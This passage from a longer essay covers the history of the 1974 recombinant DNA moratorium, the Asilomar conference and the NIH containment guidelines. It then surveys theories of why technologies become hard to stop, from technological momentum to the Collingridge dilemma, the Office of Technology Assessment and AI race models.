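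In 1972 Mertz helped find a much easier way to join DNA. The enzyme *Eco*RI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will bind together. She used it to make more of the SV40 hybrids. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had tried growing them in bacteria. She replied that she had sterilised them instead because of the hazard.

Berg's restraint did not bind anyone else. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the new method to join plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and the hybrids multiplied in *E. coli*. Boyer announced this in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The audience was excited and worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request. The conference's co-chairs,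 Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter to the academy, which asked Berg for help.

By the time Berg's committee met in April 1974, other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported. The committee wanted an international conference on the hazards but could not hold one until the following February. Some of the worrying experiments would probably be finished by then, so the committee decided to ask for a halt first.

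### The 1974 moratorium

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published their request in *Science* that July under the title *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics;
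- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked colleagues to delay the two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to contain the molecules. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would test the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile work might suffer.

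The request was made in a letter to a journal and had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg is a main source for that claim. Even if a few violations went unnoticed, compliance was remarkably high.

One reason was that very few people could do the experiments, and most of them knew one another. The eleven signatories also included several of the people with the most to lose from a pause. Boyer and Cohen had invented the technique that other researchers wanted to use, and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran a laboratory that studied tumour viruses. They asked others to join them in stopping, whereas most signatories of the 2023 open letter on pausing AI did not build the systems it proposed to pause.

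The moratorium was also easy to obey. Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group. Biologists could carry on with most of their work, and they expected a conference within months to decide what came next. An open-ended halt on the whole field would have been much harder to obey.

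NIH paid for most of the research and could later make its guidelines a condition of grants, but Grace points out that nobody enforced the moratorium. This weakens shared funding as an explanation for why researchers observed it, although they may still have been reluctant to offend the agency that paid them. They also feared that Congress would step in if they did nothing.

There was some commercial pressure, but it was slight. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, but most of the researchers observing the moratorium did not know about it.

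### The Asilomar conference, February 1975

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast on 24 February 1975, along with some lawyers and a sizeable group of journalists. The organisers mixed reports of new results with discussion of hazards because they thought scientists would get bored if they discussed only hazards. One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, remembered participants queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues at home about the results.

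Nobody had data on what the new organisms would do. Participants argued from natural selection, imagined accidents and what they knew of viruses. The question often needed expertise in infectious disease, which few of them had. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what could happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt somebody. By Berg's account, some of the audience "blanched", and the conference could no longer end without recommending something. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, planning to present it as their own without a vote because they expected to lose one. The next morning Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a show of hands, and the conference approved the statement paragraph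 by paragraph, with no more than five or six people opposed each time.

The statement allowed most of the work to go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, which were to be strictest at first. It ruled out some experiments for the time being.

Cohen voted against it and recalled seeing only two other hands raised, those of Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation. He recalled spending the next couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. Cohen objected to how the meeting was run. He said that people with contrary views were afraid to speak, that the whole thing had become "a sort of witch hunt", and that the organisers had no business writing a consensus document after the event. The organisers did edit the statement after the vote, which annoyed some who had voted for it. Lederberg's vote is surprising,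 since Berg had consulted him before suspending the SV40 work in 1971.

Cohen had a patent application pending and refused to discuss it when a colleague asked about it at the meeting. He maintained that he would not profit from it personally. Whatever his motives, a show of hands in front of the field's most powerful scientists was a poor way to find out how many people agreed with him.

### How the guidelines worked

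NIH's advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and the guidelines came out in June 1976. They mapped hazards by category and required a safeguard for each. Singer (1977) sets out the scheme in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

Some experiments were banned. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, make plant diseases worse, or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They could not give microbes a drug resistance that might make a treatment less effective. They needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of anything known to make a harmful product.

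Everything else needed two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. P3 kept the room at low pressure so air flowed inward. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets inside an isolated facility.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used the common laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, which does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain or its plasmid until no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

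The two barriers formed an AND gate in fault-tree terms, because an organism had to get out of the room and then survive. A laboratory worker who swallowed bacteria while taking antibiotics could weaken both at once, because K-12 might then settle in the gut. The guidelines therefore recommended that people on antibiotics stay away from the work.

The required levels depended mainly on where the DNA came from. For "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and insert the fragments without knowing what is in them, they included these:

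| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Primate embryos | P3 | EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Least hazardous bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked as the most hazardous because its genes might work in people and because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Embryonic tissue was less likely to be infected. DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* ranked as the least hazardous because those combinations had presumably already occurred in nature.

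Suppose a researcher in January 1977 wants to find the human insulin gene by a shotgun experiment on adult tissue. None of the prohibitions applies, but human DNA counts as primate DNA, so the experiment requires either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody has yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so the researcher needs an approved EK2 strain and a place in one of the few P4 laboratories.

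The required containment drops to P3 and EK2 if the researcher uses embryonic tissue, or first purifies the gene to 99 percent and shows that nothing harmful comes with it. Purification allows a reduction of one step in either kind of containment. Once the bacteria carrying the gene are growing as a pure, well-studied line with no harmful genes, P2 and EK1 are enough. At each stage the researcher proposes a level, a university committee checks the facilities, and the scientists who review the grant for NIH check the proposed level.

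This scheme assigned no probabilities. Singer called the estimates of hazard "conjectural and speculative", and the committee ranked experiments by how plausible and how severe the harm seemed. The ranking was enough to decide which laboratories needed the strictest physical containment. The guidelines also required a review at least once a year, so that wrong guesses could be corrected soon.

### The race for insulin

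Work on the insulin gene shows how the guidelines affected research in practice. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. He had thought that "approved" meant he could use it. His group learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria for another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

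Boyer had meanwhile co-founded Genentech and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he commissioned chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strictest rules covered natural DNA because it might carry unknown genes or viruses, but a synthetic gene carried only what the chemists had put in it. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in 1978.

Yi rightly presents this as a way round the regulations, but it was also roughly what one would want a hazard map to achieve. The rules made the more worrying route expensive, and a company with money at stake found one without that hazard. The UCSF breach is less reassuring. Scientists had kept to the 1974 moratorium when the rewards were mostly academic, but in 1977 some at UCSF broke a milder rule in a commercial race.

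### Relaxation, 1977 to 1982

NIH loosened its guidelines quickly. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), by an NIH official, describes the changes. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also let anyone propose a change, which the advisory committee would debate in public. After that it revised the rules about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments.

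By then, after ten years and millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, no harm had appeared. Talbot concludes that people had overestimated the hazards at first. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, however, argued that NIH's few risk experiments had left some core questions open. Even so, the absence of harm from millions of clones is strong evidence that the kinds people were making were safe, though weaker evidence about the experiments that the guidelines still prohibited.

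The NIH guidelines never had the force of law for all research, and the original version bound only work that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, however, and industry mostly followed them voluntarily. Companies had money for safety equipment and good reason to fear lawsuits, and by 1983, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with NIH.

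In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It appointed a board of seven people, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council accepted the recommendation.

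### Was it a success?

Grace studied Asilomar to learn whether people can prepare for a danger under the conditions that make preparing for AI look unpromising. She took six such conditions from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and checked each against the historical record.

| Condition | Did Asilomar meet it? |
|---|---|
| The problem is new | Partly. The organisms were new, but disease and invasive species were not |
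| Few eminent scientists are worried | No. Leading biologists ran the whole effort |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes. It drew on several fields and a lot of guesswork |
| The remedy is useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes. Nobody could recall an escaped microbe |
| Action begins 15 or more years ahead | No. Researchers could already do the experiments |

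Asilomar is therefore encouraging about new and speculative dangers but says little about distant ones, or about warnings that most experts dismiss.

According to Grace, the research turned out to be fairly safe, so the conference averted no disaster. Whether scientists should have known this in 1975 is still disputed, and she tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern worth acting on. Watson and Cohen were right that the danger was small, but they could not prove it at the time. Some evidence was reassuring, since millions of people had accidentally received SV40 in early polio vaccines with no sign of harm, and laboratory mutants were usually weak. But neither fact showed what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

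The episode was a false alarm, but a relatively harmless one that delayed some research by a couple of years. The main reason it did not do much more harm is that the restrictions were designed from the start to be relaxed.

Grace is more doubtful about what would have happened if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their makers had believed. Containment that halves the number of escapes is valuable if the microbe causes stomach ache, but if escapes happen monthly and a single one would end civilisation, it delays the disaster by about a month. It is also unclear whether the scientists would have agreed to stop for good. A sizeable minority thought that nobody should ever constrain science, and many badly wanted to avoid outside regulation.

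The clearest benefit was in ordinary laboratory safety. Biochemists new to the field had been drawing liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring cultures down the sink. When Berg tested his own staff around 1973, they all had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had got into their bodies. The guidelines made people learn to handle microbes properly, including natural ones that really were dangerous.

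### Who decided, and what they left out

David Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons. Both were already matters of public concern. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) describes how widely people were discussing human genetic engineering by 1973. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control research, but did not. The conference also had few specialists in public health or the environment.

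Mertz, whose experiment had started the controversy, thought that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. Critics have argued that the conference did the opposite. In their view, the people with most to gain from the research defined the problem as a technical one, which made them the only people qualified to solve it. There is evidence that keeping control was a motive. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because she thought a law would be too inflexible. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length, which Krimsky attributed to a fear of looking divided.

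Hurlbut (2025) makes the broadest version of this criticism in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should earn the public's trust by governing themselves. In his view, this idea secured scientists' autonomy in the short run and eventually produced "reactive distrust".

Berg and Singer defended the narrow agenda, saying that the participants had only a few days and that the question of whether planned experiments would make people ill could not wait. Weapons and human engineering seemed far off, and Berg thought other people would deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable". The participants also had no power over germ warfare, although one working group warned of it and called for a treaty to ban it. Berg and Baltimore believed the participants reached agreement only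 because they stuck to questions that scientific evidence could answer. Berg also thought scientists had gained a great deal of trust by raising the alarm themselves in front of reporters. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly describes the meeting as a public act, in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it before witnesses.

The narrow agenda probably did help to produce usable rules quickly, but it does little to justify inviting such a narrow group of people. The Cambridge board included outsiders without doing harm, and its conclusions suggest both that ordinary people could master the subject and that the scientists' rules were not merely self-serving. NIH adopted a similar view in 1978, when it enlarged its committee to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with expertise in law, ethics, public health and related fields.

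Leaving out deliberate misuse is harder to defend. The geneticist George Church, who was not at the conference, thinks misuse is what the participants should have worried about. Baltimore has said that natural pathogens remain more promising as weapons than engineered ones, so the omission may have done little damage. But mapping only accidents gives no warning about people who intend harm, and nobody took on the job of mapping misuse.

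Hurlbut's claim about distrust is hard to test. Protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in 1977 with chants of "we will not be cloned", and some argued that public debate should come before private profit. But they might have been just as angry, or angrier, without Asilomar.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 around 300 people returned to Asilomar for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers had plainly listened to the critics. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the participants included social scientists, regulators, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". The agenda this time included biological weapons, as well as AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms.

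The summit did not reach a conclusion about the 1975 model. The historian Luis Campos, its lead organiser, opened it with three competing accounts of the original meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elite's self-serving attempt to escape regulation. He asked participants to draw on another aspect of the 1975 meeting, the practice of meeting face to face.

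Several of them doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 conference. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that gathering the experts had been appropriate when very few people could do the work. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should have a say. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology said that scientists in 1975 assumed their organisms would stay in the laboratory, whereas some now want to engineer microbes to live outdoors, for instance to repair cracks in concrete.

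One proposal was to extend the old P1 to P4 scheme for laboratories to soil and water, using "environmental safety levels". The discussions produced no clear regulatory lines, and the summit invited groups of at least 30 participants to sign separate "entreaties" instead of issuing one agreed statement. Joff Silberg, a synthetic biologist at Rice University, called the summit "the first leg of a relay race", but some people went home frustrated.

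## Why technologies become hard to stop: ideas from 1969 to 2016

Biologists' self-restraint over recombinant DNA weakened once there was money to be made from the work. Between 1969 and 2016, historians, philosophers and economists proposed several theories of why control over a technology weakens in this way. These theories help to show how long people can wait for a map of a technology's hazards before the technology becomes hard to stop.

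### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of technological momentum from the German chemical industry. His 1969 article *Technological Momentum in History* begins with BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The ammonia went into fertiliser and then, during the war, into explosives, and BASF built a second huge works at Leuna. After the war, the company had expensive plant and a large staff expert in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other things to make with them. It moved on to methanol and then to petrol, which chemists could make by reacting coal with hydrogen, a process called hydrogenation.

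Making petrol from coal by hydrogenation was a reasonable project for Germany. The country was turning to liquid fuels and had plenty of coal, as Stranges (1984) explains in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*. BASF, by then part of the combine IG Farben, began production at Leuna in 1927. Then the price of oil collapsed and the synthetic fuel could not compete. IG Farben could write off its investment or find a customer who cared about more than price. In December 1933 the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that a blockade could not cut off, guaranteed the company a price and a market. Hughes thought the momentum of hydrogenation helped draw IG Farben into partnership with the regime. The hydrogenation plants later kept Germany fighting in the Second World War, according to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*.

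Nobody at BASF in 1913 intended any of this. Each step was a sensible use of what the previous step had left behind. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) lists the investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and users' habits that accumulate around a technology in this way. Each gives somebody a reason to carry on, because if the technology were stopped, engineers would lose the value of their skills, owners would lose their capital, and customers would have to change how they live. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg connects this to path dependence, in which an early choice changes the surroundings so much that the rejected alternatives never get a second chance.

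Hughes returned to the subject in 1994 with an essay in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* Scholars disagreed about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Hughes argued that people can shape a young system fairly freely, but that as the system matures, it does more to shape them. One of his examples was a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to supply power for making explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development scheme.

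If Hughes is right, an early halt should succeed more often than a late one. But he didn't say how fast momentum grows, so it is impossible to know whether waiting a few years for a better hazard map would make a halt much harder. The concept is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because any outcome of an attempted halt can be explained by saying that the technology had enough momentum to survive or too little. To predict the outcome, one would have to measure momentum beforehand, perhaps by counting the capital invested, the trained workers and the users.

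### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of Aston University in England, set out the dilemma that people know little about a technology's effects early on and find the technology difficult to change later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects become evident only as people turn the technology into products, deploy them, scale them up and embed them in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology harder to change.

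Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, with a lead compound added to stop engines knocking. After several workers who made the additive died, its manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General looked into the danger to the public. The committee had only a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and advised further study. Sales resumed in 1926. By the 1970s there was strong evidence that lead from exhaust fumes harmed children, but refiners and car makers had designed their products around leaded petrol. The United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

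The moratorium on leaded fuel failed because it ended before slow poisoning could show up. The ignorance was partly avoidable. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the harm would become visible only when almost everyone was using the fuel. For decades afterwards, the industry paid for most of the research. Better-funded independent studies might have settled the question a generation earlier, so early ignorance is sometimes less of a constraint than the dilemma suggests.

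Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, as he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime. For example, a utility that builds ten small power stations one after another can cancel the last six if demand falls, but it could not cancel part of a single giant station. In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge listed four signs of an inflexible technology: large units, long construction times, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

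Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that scholars often cite Collingridge but engage little with his arguments. This neglect matters because his remedy, favoring decisions that can be reversed, is more useful than the dilemma. Mapping hazards requires some idea of what will go wrong, but people can often tell whether a decision is reversible without it. The reversibility test counts heavily against releasing a gene drive that would spread without limit, even if nobody can name a specific harm.

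The four signs are less reliable than the principle behind them. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. Encryption software comes in small units, takes little capital and needs no special infrastructure, so Collingridge's list implies that it should have been easy to control. According to Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*, the controls largely failed because algorithms and code are so portable. A technology can therefore be almost impossible for a society to withdraw even if each user could easily give it up, since no government could recall every copy of the software.

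Early change is not always easy, although the dilemma assumes it is. Rafols and colleagues describe titanium dioxide nanoparticles that a university spin-off develops with a chemical company. Tile and glass makers buy the particles for their self-cleaning properties, construction companies buy the tiles, and households eventually drill into them. People make choices about the material at every stage, and the same particles may end up in solar cells or airport sensors. Even at the beginning, no regulator can steer all of this from one place. Rafols and colleagues recommend acting on demand as well, for instance through building regulations and public purchasing, which affect what people want the material for.

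### An early-warning office for Congress, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress tried to address one half of the problem, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects, before Collingridge named it. In 1971 it ended funding for an American supersonic airliner after a long fight in which members relied heavily on government and industry experts. The following year it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. OTA reported hazards directly to Congress, which had the power to fund, regulate or ban technologies.

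Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised OTA. Congressional committees usually requested the studies. For each one, staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, and typically took a year or two to write the report. The reports set out policy options and their consequences but made no recommendations. This protected OTA from charges of partisanship and made its reports easy for both sides to quote. OTA published about 750 reports, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering.

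Congress did use some of this work. A 1983 report found little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress prohibited most private employers from doing so. Another report, from 1988, warned that the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system might fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Congress kept funding the system, though at lower levels than the administration wanted.

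OTA also studied synthetic fuel, the technology that IG Farben had found hard to abandon. In 1980 Congress had set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise fuel from coal and shale. OTA raised doubts about the programme, and in 1985 Congress voted to abolish the corporation, probably mainly because falling oil prices had removed the case for the subsidy. Defenders of OTA have credited it with helping to save billions of dollars. Oil prices had also fallen in Germany around 1930, but by then IG Farben had a giant works to protect, whereas the American programme had completed very little.

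Much of OTA's work was not especially early, because committees asked about matters already before them, usually technologies that people were already arguing about. Critics also complained that the reports arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform, and that other agencies, such as the Congressional Research Service, did similar work. Some conservatives resented the missile defence studies. Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Congress stopped funding OTA, which cost about $20 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. The law that created it is still in force.

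The 1992 process safety rules required American chemical companies to act on the hazards they found, but Congress had no duty to act on the findings of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which made the office easy to close. An early-warning office also struggles to win supporters because people rarely notice a harm that did not happen.

### The completion conjecture

OTA's founders assumed that a warning could still change what happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that, in the very long run, warnings may not change which capabilities humanity obtains. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

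Sandberg argues that general progress makes particular inventions easier. Even if people neglect a technology, better instruments and deeper understanding will gradually make it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough or people reach the same capability by another route. In his view, deciding not to fund a technology therefore delays it but does not prevent it. He cites Leonardo da Vinci, who sketched an aircraft lifted by a screw a few centuries before helicopters flew, and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s that engineers had mostly built by 1991. These examples are weak evidence, because anyone who looks for old ideas that came true will find some, and ideas that nobody ever built are harder to notice.

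The conjecture assumes that people continue to do research, so it would not apply to a civilisation that gave up research altogether. Banning a single technology would not be enough to escape it, because research in general would continue. If the conjecture is true, permanently relinquishing one technology requires either giving up science or policing the ban for ever.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that his conjecture is true, and he describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to achieve. Or people might continue with science but never develop some technology that they could have. Advocates of relinquishment hope for the second outcome. The conjecture implies that it won't happen, but Bostrom gives little evidence for this.

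The conjecture also gives no dates, so it counts a halt that lasts a century as a failure, even though such a halt might be a great success by any other standard. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability is different from using it. The results may depend on which technologies come first and on the laws and customs in place when they arrive.

Another argument for inevitability needs no assumption about the long run. Sandberg summarises the "unilateralist's curse", which he, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas described in 2016. Suppose that a technology would do more harm than good, that any one group can release it, and that every group means well but may misjudge it. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

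1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 100 groups, the probability is above 99 percent. This helps to explain why the 1974 moratorium was easier to keep than one on a widely available technique would be. But the 99 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the groups decide independently. Groups that talk to each other and share evidence, for example through a public hazard map, can correct one another's mistakes.

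### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's practical proposal is older than the conjecture. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. He accepted that an imperfect ban can be good enough when violations do limited damage, as with a few illegal factories making ozone-destroying chemicals. But he wrote that "even a single breach could be terminal" if the ban were on a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural world.

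He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. For example, vaccines, sensors and protective equipment should come before new biological weapons. The world might end up with the same amount of technology, but people would spend less time exposed to dangers without a defence.

Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Some modify the dangerous technology, such as the coded locks the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others reduce the damage it causes, as seat belts do. A third group replaces it, as safer chemicals replaced those that destroyed ozone. He thinks speeding up protection is politically easier than slowing down danger, since researchers resist funding cuts and welcome new money. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse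 here, because if a protective project is worthwhile, a single funder who recognises this is enough to start it.

It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that reflect little radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that some cases are easy, especially when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could foresee that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive than a chemical one because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

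Differential development thus requires at least a rough hazard map, and it gives the map's readers an alternative to halting development. It is less helpful when the same technology is both protective and dangerous. Bostrom wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it might help build defences, although he thought superintelligence was dangerous too. An argument about the order in which technologies should arrive can therefore support speeding up one that other people want to stop.

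### A race between two teams

Besides the momentum that comes from what people have already built, developers can feel unable to stop because of what they expect somebody else to build. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), published in a journal in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. They had AI in mind but thought the model would fit other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever succeeds first.

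In the two-team case, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, regardless of the loser's precautions.

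A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given the other's choice. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither team wants to change its choice.

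Suppose first that nobody knows any capabilities, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. Against this, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/2, so

s = µ/2e, or 1 if that is smaller.

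If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is s = c/(1 + e), again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care because they are likely to win without neglecting safety.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose A leads by Δ. B will cut its own safety to catch up until winning at that level of safety is worth no more to it than letting A win, which happens when B's safety has fallen to (1 − e) times A's. To stay ahead, A can therefore keep its safety no higher than Δ/e. If the gap is greater than e, A can be completely safe.

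An example with e = 1 and µ = 2 shows how much depends on the gap. A has a capability of 1.5 throughout.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if B has 1.2 | Chance of disaster if B has 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0 |

Public information is dreadful when the teams are close and excellent when they are far apart. To find the overall danger, one has to average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these results for two teams:

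| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster. So does a higher µ, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, and one point matters less when capabilities vary widely. More competitors usually increase the risk. In the first row, where teams have no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent.

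Surprisingly, the outcome in every row is safest when the teams know neither team's capability. Whether it is worse for them to know only their own capability or both teams' capabilities depends on the other numbers, as the last row shows.

Part of this result comes from an unrealistic assumption. In the model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a team's score, A's chance of winning becomes

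e^(mk_A) / (e^(mk_A) + e^(mk_B)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, A wins about 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. In the case they plot, which has high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, its main effect is to show some teams that they are too far behind to bother racing. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but few real developers are ignorant of their own abilities.

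The original model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and allows each of two states to pause completely. When the states think a disaster would be bad enough, pausing is each state's best choice, whatever the other does. When they think it would be somewhat less bad, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each has to trust the other to keep to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions another of the model's assumptions, that the winner gains a decisive advantage. The model therefore shows how a race can make careful people reckless, but not that any particular technology is in such a race.

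### What the race model implies for publishing hazard maps

The information in the race model is about capabilities. Each team already knows exactly how much risk every cut in safety adds, so the model does not show that publishing hazard maps is dangerous.

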